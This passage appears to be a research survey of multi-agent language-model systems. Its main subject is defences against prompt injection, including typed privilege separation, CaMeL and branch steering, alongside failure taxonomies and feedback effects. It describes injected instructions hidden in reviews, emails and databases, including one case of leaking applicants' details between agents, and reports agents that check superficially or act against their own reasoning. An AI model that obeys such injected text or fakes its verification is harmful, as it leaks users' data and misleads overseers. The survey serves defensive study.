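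$$\text{if } T \subseteq P \text{ and } T' \subseteq T, \text{ then } T' \subseteq P.$$

Noninterference can't be a property of this kind, because we can't detect a leak from a single run. If the screen shows 1, we have to know whether it could also have shown 1 if the patient had been healthy, which depends on other runs. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. Mathematically, it is a set of acceptable systems, each of which is a set of runs.

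Removing some of a system's possible runs can break a hyperproperty. In one example, a system freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A programmer then implements this design with a program that always outputs the secret. The design allows every run of this program, but the program's output reveals the secret.

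Connecting components has a similar effect. By itself, the display program has four possible runs, since both its random bit and the reply can be 0 or 1. Two of these show 0 and two show 1. Once the program is connected to a healthy patient's records, the reply always equals the random bit, so only two runs remain possible, and both show 0. The connection breaks secrecy by removing runs that had kept an outsider uncertain, not by adding a bad one. This is also why Abadi and Lamport's rule doesn't help here. As McLean showed, the rule applies to properties of individual runs, which excludes secrecy properties of this type.

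Some hyperproperties still hold when runs are removed. One requires that any two runs that look the same to the public at the start also look the same to the public afterwards. Removing runs can't break it, because it never requires another run to exist. But the display program would fail it even before any runs are removed, because its random bit changes what the public sees. Most language models that write public text would fail it too, because they normally choose their words partly at random. For such models, this definition may rule out too much, and the more permissive one may stop holding when components are combined.

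Besides secrecy, Clarkson and Schneider mention a limit on the mean response time over all runs of a system as a requirement of this type, and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, adds robustness. Checking robustness requires comparing at least two runs to see whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. Finkbeiner surveys methods for specifying, checking and monitoring hyperproperties. But a monitor that judges each run of an AI system separately can't establish that the system is robust or keeps secrets, even if it judges every run correctly.

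### Only what someone wrote down

The most important limit applies to all of these guarantees, whether or not they survive composition. They cover only the properties that someone wrote down. A small test by Bollig and colleagues shows what this means in practice. They asked several language models to write a workflow that would spread an arithmetic calculation over three agents. The expression was

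$$(2-4)\times(2+3)+\frac{3}{3-x},$$

with $x$ equal to 2 or 3. If $x$ is 3, the calculation divides by zero, and the instructions said that the whole result should then be 0. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote ten workflows. All ten passed the checks at the first attempt and ran without deadlock, but only six gave the right answer. The incorrect workflows had replaced only the fraction by 0 and returned −10. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini failed the checks every time at first. After repeated attempts it produced ten acceptable workflows, nine of which were correct. These numbers are far too small to rank the models, but they show that passing the checks and getting the right answer are different things.

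Forgetting to make one component wait for another can matter more than a wrong sum. In another of their workflows, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and then immediately sends it to an executor. The program that writes the final summary always waits for the reviewer's critique, and the proof guarantees that it can't get stuck. But the executor doesn't wait, so it may carry out the whole plan before the reviewer has finished reading it. This is deliberate in the example. A designer who wants approval first can put the executor's step after the reviewer's, and projection will preserve that order. The system is free of deadlocks either way, so the proof won't show that a designer forgot to require approval.

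## Can typed messages stop outside text from redirecting an agent?

When a language model handles someone's email, it receives the user's request and the emails as a single stream of text. If a stranger's email contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though the user had written it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines prompt injection as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. It calls the injection indirect when the instructions arrive in outside material such as a web page, a document or a tool's result. Jailbreaking, by contrast, usually means getting a model to break its safety rules.

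Ordinary programs mostly avoid this problem because instructions and data reach them by separate routes. *AgentSecBench* (2026) lists type systems, call boundaries and fixed control flow among the mechanisms that keep the two apart. In a language-model agent, the boundary is often only a sentence in the prompt about which text to trust. Developers can train models to follow that sentence, or add filters that look for suspicious text, but attackers can adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called PIGuard on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The filter stopped every attack from a fixed set, but 28% worked after another language model rewrote them using only each version's success rate as feedback.

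### Separating reading from acting

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed a structural remedy, the dual-model pattern. It applies privilege separation, an old security principle that gives the power to act only to parts of a system that outsiders can't reach. A privileged model reads the user's request, chooses the actions and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text.

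Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, explain how the two work together. The privileged model might ask the quarantined one to find an email address in a document. Ordinary software stores the answer under a name such as VAR. The privileged model can then order an email to VAR without seeing what VAR contains, and the software fills in the address when it sends the email. An instruction hidden in the document may fool the quarantined model, but all that model can do is return a wrong answer. (The wrong answer could be the attacker's own address, so this isn't harmless.)

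The drawback is that the privileged model can't base a decision on text it never sees. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls a task "data independent" if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data contain. Forwarding a document to a colleague is data independent, but fixing a reported bug isn't, because the right edits depend on the report. If no information from the quarantined model can reach the privileged model, the system can only solve data-independent tasks.

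### Letting typed values through

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model send the other model integers, decimal numbers, Booleans (true or false) and items from a list that the designer fixed in advance, but not free text. A message can combine several of these values, though arrays have to be short because a long array of numbers could encode text. A single huge integer could do the same, so it seems wise to limit the range of integers as well.

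Even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model, that model can send only values of the permitted types, none of which is an instruction the attacker wrote. This protection therefore doesn't depend on how well either model resists manipulation.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents to test the idea, each with and without the defence. The first shops in WebShop, a simulated online store. Its quarantined model gives each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. The attack was an instruction in a review, meant to steer the agent away from the product the user wanted.

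The second agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots, and the privileged agent compares these slots with the user's calendar. Here the attacker tried to get private details from the calendar.

The third repairs software. Its quarantined model reads a bug report and returns the type of bug (from a list of about fifty), the likely difficulty of the repair, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planning model that does not receive the report uses this information to write three repair plans. A quarantined judge returns the number of the best plan, and the privileged agent carries it out. The attack asked for an unrelated extra file.

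| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks successful, undefended | Attacks successful, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug repair | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence did not measurably reduce performance on shopping and meetings, where the results differed by only three of 500 requests and one of 100 meetings. It greatly reduced performance on bug repair, from 123 of 180 bugs fixed to 81. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to bug reports' reliance on natural language, much of which categories and line numbers can't convey. They also needed considerable testing to find a suitable schema. The zeros in the last column are credible mainly because the types rule out this kind of attack. By themselves they would be weak evidence, since each agent faced only one fixed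 attack text.

### What a valid value can still do

The guarantee covers injected instructions but not false information, which Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude. A dishonest reviewer can still lie about a product, and the resulting score may change what the agent buys. An instruction in a review can also make the quarantined model return whatever score the attacker wants.

Each score has 11 possible values, so one review produces one of $11 \times 11 = 121$ pairs, which carry at most $\log_2 121 \approx 6.9$ bits. A developer could try the privileged agent on every pair. The scores of ten reviews can carry 69 bits. Taking the median of each score removes most of this capacity, because the median of whole numbers from 0 to 10 is always a whole or half number, which leaves 21 possible values. The two medians carry at most $\log_2 441 \approx 8.8$ bits, however many reviews there are.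 The number of reviews, which the agent also sees, adds a little more.

Such a narrow channel stops an attacker from sending sentences, but it doesn't stop bad purchases, since choosing between two products takes only one bit. The median helps somewhat here too. Suppose five honest reviews give support scores of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, with a median of 4. One false review scoring 10 raises the median to 5, and two raise it to 6. The attacker needs six to raise it to 10. The agent sees the number of reviews so it can be careful when there are few, but posting many false reviews also raises that number.

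Types also protect only the fields that the designer restricts. Jacob and colleagues treat only the reviews as untrusted, so the shopping agent reads the rest of the product page directly, including the description. In a marketplace where anyone can sell, the description would need a barrier too. The meeting agent has a less obvious gap. The other person's description of the meeting goes into the user's calendar without the privileged agent reading it, but that agent can read the calendar, so it may read the description when the user asks for another meeting. To prevent this, the software would have to record that the description came from outside.

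*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents FIDES, a planner that labels each value with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When a quarantined model answers a question about untrusted text, the label also includes the answer's type. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, with Booleans at the bottom, then fixed lists, then strings. A policy can let a Boolean derived from a web page influence a consequential action while blocking a string from the same page, because the Boolean limits the page's influence to one bit. Whether one bit is acceptable depends on the question, since a false "yes" to whether the user has already approved an invoice could be expensive.

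### Fixing the plan in advance

Another approach lets outside text pass through the agent's tools but stops it from affecting which tools the agent uses. In the "plan-then-execute" pattern, one of six that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the agent lists its actions before it reads any outside data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add another action or change the address, but it can change what the email says.

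A stricter pattern gives each outside document to a separate model. For example, if the task is to collect a month's invoices, each model reads one file and returns a Boolean for whether it is an invoice. Malicious text in a file can cause that file to be included, but it can't affect how the models judge the other files. All six patterns give up some flexibility in exchange for security. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model, so they restrict agents to narrower jobs.

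Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a more ambitious system, CaMeL, in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues summarise how it works in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). A privileged model writes a Python program based only on the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. A quarantined model processes any untrusted text that the program needs to interpret. Special software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

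The policy can stop some attacks that a fixed plan allows. For example, it can block an email containing private data to someone who isn't authorised to read it, even if the program includes a step to send it. However, it can't check whether an email to the right person is true. The tracking also has weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python such as dynamic typing, where a variable's type can change while the program runs, prevent strong guarantees about information flow. It proposes using a simpler language designed for security. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that a value can also keep its "trusted" label when an untrusted condition determined it.

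### What the protection costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, "while maintaining comparable task performance". In 2026, Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall. But on four of the five models, it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. Other defences caused substantial drops too. With one called DRIFT, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from completing 70.2% of tasks to 45.6%.

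Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates work on industrial equipment to four specialists. Protecting every agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so it may shrink as models improve at planning.

Most of the failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. In several cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the exact machine or period requested and returned data for a similar one. An ordinary agent might have noticed the substitution, but the program that used the answer had already been written and kept running.

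With a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", the agent can't know which actions it needs until it has read the list. Ma and colleagues found that such requests were the easiest to attack. On GPT-4o-mini without any defence, attacks succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 64% and 43% for two kinds of more specific request. With DRIFT or a similar system, Progent, attacks succeeded in at most 11% of these cases, partly because both systems often permitted only tools that read data. That restriction may leave much of the requested work undone.

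Planning is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because a screen can show many different things. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for the situations it could foresee. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks.

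At each branch, quarantined models examine the screen and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The planner never sees the screen, so a web page can't give it instructions. But a deceptive page can cause a false "yes" or a wrong location for a button, and so lead the agent to take a harmful step that the plan allows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and it requires no new instruction or invalid message. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes deciding beforehand what each branch may do, which would limit the damage from taking a wrong branch.

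Copying CaMeL's principle doesn't guarantee its results, either. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version on agents that run text commands on a computer, and attacks succeeded about as often as without it. The paper applies this conclusion only to its own adaptation, which checked commands but didn't reproduce the whole CaMeL system.

### Connecting protected agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues show this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. The user asks the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of some job applications, but the database contains a hidden instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treat the database text as data, but the coordinator's program then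 inserts the summary into its instructions to the notification agent. The notification agent treats all of this text as its user's request, so it also sends the details to the outside address.

The interface between the agents had a single text field for both instructions and data. Peters-Gill and colleagues replace it with two fields, so that the coordinator's call looks roughly like this:

```
notification_agent(
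    message="Send the provided summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary}
)
```

The notification agent's privileged model receives the message but not the contents of the variables. To enforce this, the software checks where the text came from and refuses any message that depends on a tool's output. An ordinary type check wouldn't be enough, because the instruction and the summary are both strings.

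In tests with 949 attack cases for each of the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately. The remaining successes all involved data that became instructions when passed between agents. With the two-field interface, no attack succeeded, and performance on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. However, the attacks were weak by current standards, since none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection.

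The case for the two-field interface therefore rests mostly on Peters-Gill and colleagues' argument that outside data can no longer add steps to any agent's plan. The argument requires the agents to form a tree, in which each takes instructions from only one other. Agents that message each other as equals or share a memory may have no clear source of trusted instructions, and the argument doesn't yet extend to them.

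## Do structured messages make teams of language models fail less often?

Teams of language models often fail even when no one attacks them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates between 41% and 87% in popular open-source systems, depending on the system and its tasks. The experiments closest to a direct test suggest that structured messages reduce such failures, sometimes by a lot. But these experiments also changed other things, usually the order in which agents speak or what they have to check, and those changes may account for much of the benefit.

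### What goes wrong in these teams

Cemri and colleagues had six experts read 150 traces, each a complete record of a team's work. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. From these they developed MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), a list of 14 failure modes. Three experts then separately labelled 15 of the traces, five at a time, and refined the definitions after each round until their agreement reached 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces. One trace can contain several failures.

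| Category | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disregards the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disregards its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
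| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholds information | 0.9% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Stops too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks little or nothing | 8.2% |
| | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% |

None of the 14 modes is a malformed message, so a schema check alone would probably catch few of these failures. Rules about order look more promising. In principle, a protocol could limit repeated steps, prevent restarts, and end a run after the last required step but not before. The four modes that such rules address make up more than a third of the failures. (Deadlock freedom, which some protocols guarantee by proof, is a different property, and a team that never gets stuck can still repeat itself or stop too soon.)

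A required field can also help when an agent leaves something out. In one trace, an agent in charge of a phone service knew what format a username had to have but didn't tell its supervisor, which then repeatedly failed to log in. A declared type for the username would have made the requirement visible. But withheld information accounts for less than 1% of the failures. Much more often, an agent reasons correctly and then does something else.

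Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard message formats would fix most misalignment. The agents they studied already shared a framework and a language, but still failed to work out what their teammates needed to know. One of the systems, HyperAgent, used a standard message with separate fields for background and the request. Its most frequent failures were repeated steps and incorrect checks. Even so, they list standardised communication among the remedies that deserve more research, because free text leaves the sender's intentions ambiguous.

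### Documents versus conversation

Two of the systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, are natural to compare because both imitate a software company, with agents in different jobs writing a program together. In MetaGPT, each agent hands the next a document in a fixed format. ChatDev's agents work in pairs and talk until they agree that a step is complete.

On the same 100 programming tasks, with GPT-4o in both systems, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and misalignment, but 1.56 times as many in verification. Cemri and colleagues also counted each failure mode for two open models, using 100 traces for each combination of model and system. Adding up their counts by category gives:

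| Category | Qwen2.5-Coder, ChatDev | Qwen2.5-Coder, MetaGPT | CodeLlama, ChatDev | CodeLlama, MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 230 | 51 | 361 | 304 |
| Misalignment between agents | 34 | 32 | 279 | 139 |
| Verification | 29 | 130 | 161 | 137 |

With Qwen, most of the difference came from two design failures. Repeated steps fell from 96 traces to 35, and failures to recognise when to stop fell from 94 to 3. Misalignment barely improved, though we would expect it to improve most if fixed formats mainly helped agents understand each other. An assembly line is finished when the last agent has done its job, whereas two agents in conversation have to decide that they are finished. This effect comes from the order of work, so MetaGPT might have kept most of it even if its agents had passed each other plain prose.

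The results for CodeLlama, a much weaker model, fit the opposite view better. Its misalignment failures fell by half, and cases where it acted against its own reasoning fell from 93 to 18. Weak models may benefit more from structured messages, but two models are too few to tell.

The comparison has other confounds. Cemri and colleagues suggest that ChatDev had fewer verification failures with GPT-4o because it has separate phases for review and testing. The two systems also use different roles and prompts, and ChatDev explicitly encourages agents to ask for details before they answer.

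The counts are approximate because a language model labelled the failures, and in a validation test it found 77% of those that human experts had marked. Failure modes also differ in how much they matter. In a smaller comparison of successful and unsuccessful runs, failing to recognise when to stop appeared only in unsuccessful runs, while incorrect verification was common in both. So MetaGPT's extra verification failures may have harmed its results less than we would expect from their number.

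Changes to ChatDev that left its conversations in free text also helped. The unmodified system solved 8 of 32 programming tasks. In some runs, the agent playing the chief product officer ended a discussion before the chief executive agreed. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role instructions so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, and ChatDev then solved 11 tasks. Another version solved 13. In that version, work continued until the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds. The numbers are small, but the larger gain came from changing who had to approve what.

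### The same team with and without a protocol

*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test because it keeps the system the same and changes its messages. It gave teams three kinds of task in which each agent sees only part of the situation, and ran each with and without a protocol. The paper uses "protocol" to mean message formats as well as rules of interaction.

The first task splits the evidence for a question between two agents. The agents talk freely unless they are using the protocol, which requires them to mark each line they send as a question, a response or a final answer. The score measures how many words the team's answer shares with the correct one.

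In the second task, five agents with private calendars look for a 20-minute meeting slot that suits everyone. Both versions keep a record of suggested and rejected slots. The protocol adds three phases. Agents first name the broad periods when they are free, then propose exact slots, and finally vote 0 or 1 on each slot in a numbered list. Agents using the protocol send typed lists instead of sentences.

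The third is a game in which four to eight agents collect wood, sand and stone on a grid and carry them to warehouses. Here the protocol replaces a free-form message with three parts, which might look like this:

```
STATE: id=Agent_0; loc=(3,14); carry=none; goal=explore; action=right
OBS:   warehouse at (3,15), room for 8 sand
MSG:   You could bring your sand here.
```

Ordinary code writes the first line. The second must come from evidence the agent has, and only the third is the model's own sentence. Additional checks, called guards, reject coordinates, quantities and capacity claims that the evidence doesn't support.

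This table gives the scores out of 100 for the four models that did all three tasks. The game scores are from the version in which agents choose whether to send a message and to whom.

| Model | Split evidence, without → with | Meetings, without → with | Game, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 43.4 → 49.7 | 2.0 → 42.0 | 59.0 → 60.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 50.9 → 55.5 | 36.5 → 62.5 | 28.6 → 30.4 |
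| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.4 → 55.2 | 38.0 → 63.0 | 59.0 → 60.1 |
| Qwen-Plus | 55.8 → 59.2 | 40.0 → 63.5 | 59.8 → 62.1 |

The protocol helped every model on every task, which is good evidence that the protocol as a whole works. But the gains varied enormously, and the largest came on the meeting task, where the protocol changed the most things other than the format. It gave the agents a method for searching as well as a way to write down the results.

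One set of calendars shows both effects. With records but no protocol, four agents voted for a slot at 8:00 on the fourth day, while the fifth just repeated the date and time. Although the slot suited everyone, the coordinating model kept it listed as undecided until time ran out. A field that accepts only 0 or 1 would have forced the fifth agent to give a clear answer. With the protocol, the team did agree on that slot, but it had also surveyed the broad periods first, which had already put the fourth morning at the top of the list.

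The split-evidence task has a similar confound. In one case, two agents had to find out which of two authors had won more prizes. Without the protocol, the first agent saw no prizes for one author in its own documents and named the other before its partner had sent anything. With the protocol, it asked whether its partner knew of more prizes, and the team got the right answer. Chu and colleagues note that one version of their instructions required a question in the first message and forbade a final answer there, a rule that would presumably help in free text too.

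The game comes closest to a test of format, and its gains were the smallest. Letting agents message a teammate of their choice raised scores by 3 to 9 points over having only their own records, and the format added about 1 to 2 more. When the software chose recipients at random, the protocol added between 1 and 4 points, but the team still did worse than one that chose its recipients and wrote freely. Chu and colleagues averaged five runs per map and report no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of a one-point gain is luck. The gains may also come from the content of the messages rather than their format, because the guards remove false claims and the code-written line always includes the sender's position and load.

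Structured messages cut the text that agents sent each other by 45–73% in the split-evidence task. In the game, they always reduced this text, but not always the text that models generated while preparing messages. When recipients were random, DeepSeek generated about 24% more preparatory text with the protocol than without it.

Formats can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for testing these systems, examined AgentVerse, a team framework in which one step requires a model to list a fixed number of agents in a set format. With a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, more than half of the team's errors on two standard tests, MMLU-Pro and MATH, were formatting problems that left the team without a final answer. Stronger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a fair comparison has to count them as failures of the structured version.

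### How a wrong value spreads

Suppose a shop has 21 boxes of milk and its stock-counting agent reports 12. The schema accepts any integer between 0 and 100, so the report passes. The ordering agent is set to keep 50 boxes in the shop, so it orders 38 instead of 29, which is also a valid order. The warehouse then plans its deliveries around 38. The stock-counting agent made the only mistake, and the ordering agent and the warehouse responded correctly to the numbers they received.

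One advantage of free text is that an agent can qualify its answer. The first agent might have written "12, but I couldn't see the back shelf", and a careful reader would have asked for a recount. A field that holds only an integer leaves no room for that warning. The designer can add a field for how reliable the count is, but only if they think of it beforehand, and a model that misread the shelf may still report its count as reliable.

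Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, studied how such mistakes survive a conversation. They used 32 puzzles that a single model can usually solve when it sees all the information. They then split each puzzle between two copies of the model and measured the loss:

$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{pair}},$$

where $s_{\text{solo}}$ is the average score of one copy with the whole puzzle and $s_{\text{pair}}$ is the average score of two copies with half each. The single copy also got one chance to revise its answer, so that the pair didn't benefit merely from having several turns. Across 11 models, the weakest lost about half of their solo success. Stronger models lost less, but even the best lost something.

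Failed conversations typically went wrong in four ways: an agent stated a fact that neither half of the puzzle contained, an agent didn't ask its partner for a fact it lacked, the pair decided without combining both halves, or the receiving agent accepted the proposed answer without working it out again. A message schema could require a question or a combined list of facts. But an invented fact can still have the type the schema requires, and no format can make the receiver redo the work.

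Sun and colleagues added instructions to the prompt to counter all four problems, which recovered about 38% of the loss. Leaving out only the instruction to recompute the answer cut the recovery to about 10%, the largest drop from removing any one instruction. The agents always wrote in free text, so the study doesn't compare message formats, but it suggests that what receivers do with a message matters a great deal.

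Agents tend to trust the messages they receive. In *AgentsNet* (Grötschla and colleagues, 2025), networks of language models worked on problems such as colouring a graph by exchanging messages with their neighbours, and agents generally accepted the information their neighbours sent. In one MASBench game, an agent carrying sand trusted a teammate's message over its own current reading. According to the message, a warehouse had room for four units of sand, but when the agent arrived, its reading showed room for none. The agent blamed "a sync lag", decided to trust "the team's verified report" and tried to unload anyway, which failed. Chu and colleagues couldn't determine why the two figures differed. It would be worth testing whether a tidy, official-looking format makes agents trust messages more, since that could cancel some of the format's benefits.

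In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues estimated how much different team designs amplify errors relative to a single agent. Teams of independent agents amplified them 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. This suggests that checking agents' work before combining it can stop some errors from spreading. The independent agents didn't exchange messages while they worked, so the comparison doesn't show whether the format of messages matters.

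But a checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. So a second model asked to confirm the warehouse's count of 12 may misread the shelf in the same way as the first, and confirm the wrong count in a valid message.

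Cemri and colleagues saw a simpler form of this problem. Many checking agents in their traces were prompted to check thoroughly but did only superficial checks, such as whether a program compiled. One chess program passed review despite breaking the rules of chess. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a more recent classification of such failures, cautions that superficial monitoring can make unreliable systems appear more trustworthy. A schema check could mislead people in the same way if they assume that a valid message has been verified.

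### Changing only the format

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, come close to an experiment that would settle the question, but they vary how the team is organised instead of how its agents write to each other. They gave the same 100 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market to five teams. In one, three agents made forecasts independently and the software averaged them. In the other four, the agents debated, followed a planner, worked in sequence, or continued until they agreed. All the teams used the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template, with only the role instructions changed.

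The comparison uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

$$B = \text{UNC} + \text{REL} - \text{RES}.$$

UNC depends only on the questions. REL measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and RES measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose half of the events happen. A team that always answers 50% has no calibration error, but its forecasts don't distinguish between events, so REL and RES are both 0 and it scores 0.25. If a second team says 90% for half the questions and 10% for the rest, and the events happen at those rates, its RES is 0.16 and its score is 0.09. The split is useful because teams with equal scores can fail in different ways. For example, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted that forcing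 agents to agree would give low RES, because it removes their different views.

Three of their five predictions, one for each team, were right about the direction. But no difference between two teams remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 350 questions per team. The experiment is more useful as an example of how to hold other factors constant. It also shows how hard this is, since the sequential team used about 3.6 times as much text per question as the independent one.

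To isolate the effect of structure, an experimenter would need to keep the agents, tasks, roles and order of turns the same and vary only the message format. One group could write freely, another could write under fixed headings, and a third could fill in typed fields that software checks. All three formats should be able to express the same facts, because otherwise the test would also measure the effect of missing information. Any instruction to ask questions or recheck answers should go to every group. Guards like those in MASBench should be a separate condition, because they check a message against evidence as well as checking its form.

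To separate the effect on senders from the effect on receivers, an experimenter could also record a set of messages, have people or software rewrite each one in all three formats without changing its content, and give them to otherwise identical receivers. Some messages should contain a planted wrong value of the correct type, such as 12 instead of 21. If receivers act on the error less often when it comes in a typed field, structure helps stop wrong values from spreading. A higher rate would mean that the format makes receivers accept values too readily.

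Such a test needs about 1,250 runs per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 30% with free text to 25% with a typed format, at the usual 5% significance level. Giving every group the same tasks and comparing results task by task could reduce that number.

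## Can feedback among valid messages destabilise or lock a system?

The runaway milk orders were an example of feedback, even though every message was valid. In feedback, a component's output changes what other components do, and their responses come back to it as input. If the messages are quantities, each response may be larger than the change that prompted it, so small disturbances grow. If the messages are choices, every agent that picks the popular option makes it more popular, and the whole group may get stuck with it. Limiting the values in a message does little to prevent either problem, but limiting how strongly a component may respond works better, at least for quantities.

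### How a chain of orders amplifies demand

Suppose a shop orders milk from a warehouse, the warehouse orders from a distributor, the distributor orders from a dairy, and the dairy orders raw milk from farms. The only message is a daily order quantity. Orders in such chains usually vary more than customers' purchases do, and the variation grows with each step away from the customer. Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect.

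Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculate how large the effect is under a common ordering rule. Each stage forecasts demand by averaging the last $p$ days, and an order takes $L$ days to arrive. Every day, the stage orders enough to replace what it just sold and to keep $L$ days of forecast demand in stock or on the way. When a new day enters the average and an old one drops out, the forecast changes by $1/p$ of the difference between them, so the stock target changes by $L/p$ of it. If $D_t$ is demand on day $t$, the order is

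$$q_t = D_{t-1} + \frac{L}{p}\,(D_{t-1} - D_{t-1-p}).$$

If demand on one day is independent of demand on other days, the variance of the orders divided by the variance of demand is

$$\left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 = 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}.$$

Safety stock adds more variation in the model, so this value is a lower bound on the ratio. With $L = 2$ and $p = 5$, the bound is 2.12.

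One busy day shows where the number comes from. Suppose the shop normally sells 50 boxes a day but sells 60 on Monday. Its next order is for 64 boxes, 60 to replace what it sold and 4 because the forecast has gone up. Five days later, Monday drops out of the average, so the shop orders only 46. Sales differed from normal by 10 boxes on one day, while orders differed by 14 and later by 4. The squared differences for orders add up to $14^2 + 4^2$, which is 2.12 times the $10^2$ for sales.

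The warehouse sees only the shop's orders, so it treats them as demand and amplifies them again. Over four stages, the lower bound on the variance ratio is $2.12^4$, or about 20. If all four stages follow the rule exactly, with no safety stock, the dairy responds to that one busy Monday by ordering 88 boxes, then 6, then 69, then 46, five days apart. The ratio in this case is about 38, because one stage's orders are no longer independent of each other. All of these orders would pass a schema that accepts any integer from 0 to 100.

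Adding a field to the message helps more than narrowing the existing one. If every order also reported the shop's actual sales, all four stages could forecast from the same figures, and the lower bound would fall from 20 to about 9. Chen and colleagues show that sharing this information reduces the bullwhip effect but can't eliminate it. A longer average would also help, since the ratio for one stage is only 1.22 when $p = 20$. But $p$ is part of each program's forecasting method, so the interface doesn't restrict it.

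### Limiting how strongly components respond

Orders in this chain travel in one direction, so a disturbance can grow at most once per stage, whereas in a loop it can keep growing.

Suppose the warehouse tells the shop how long delivery will take. When delivery slows, the shop orders extra milk to be safe, and the extra orders slow delivery further. Say the shop orders 20 extra boxes for each extra day, and every 10 extra boxes add a day. If a truck breaks down and delays delivery by one day, the shop orders 20 extra boxes, which add two days. It then orders 40 extra boxes, which add four days, and the added delay keeps doubling each round.

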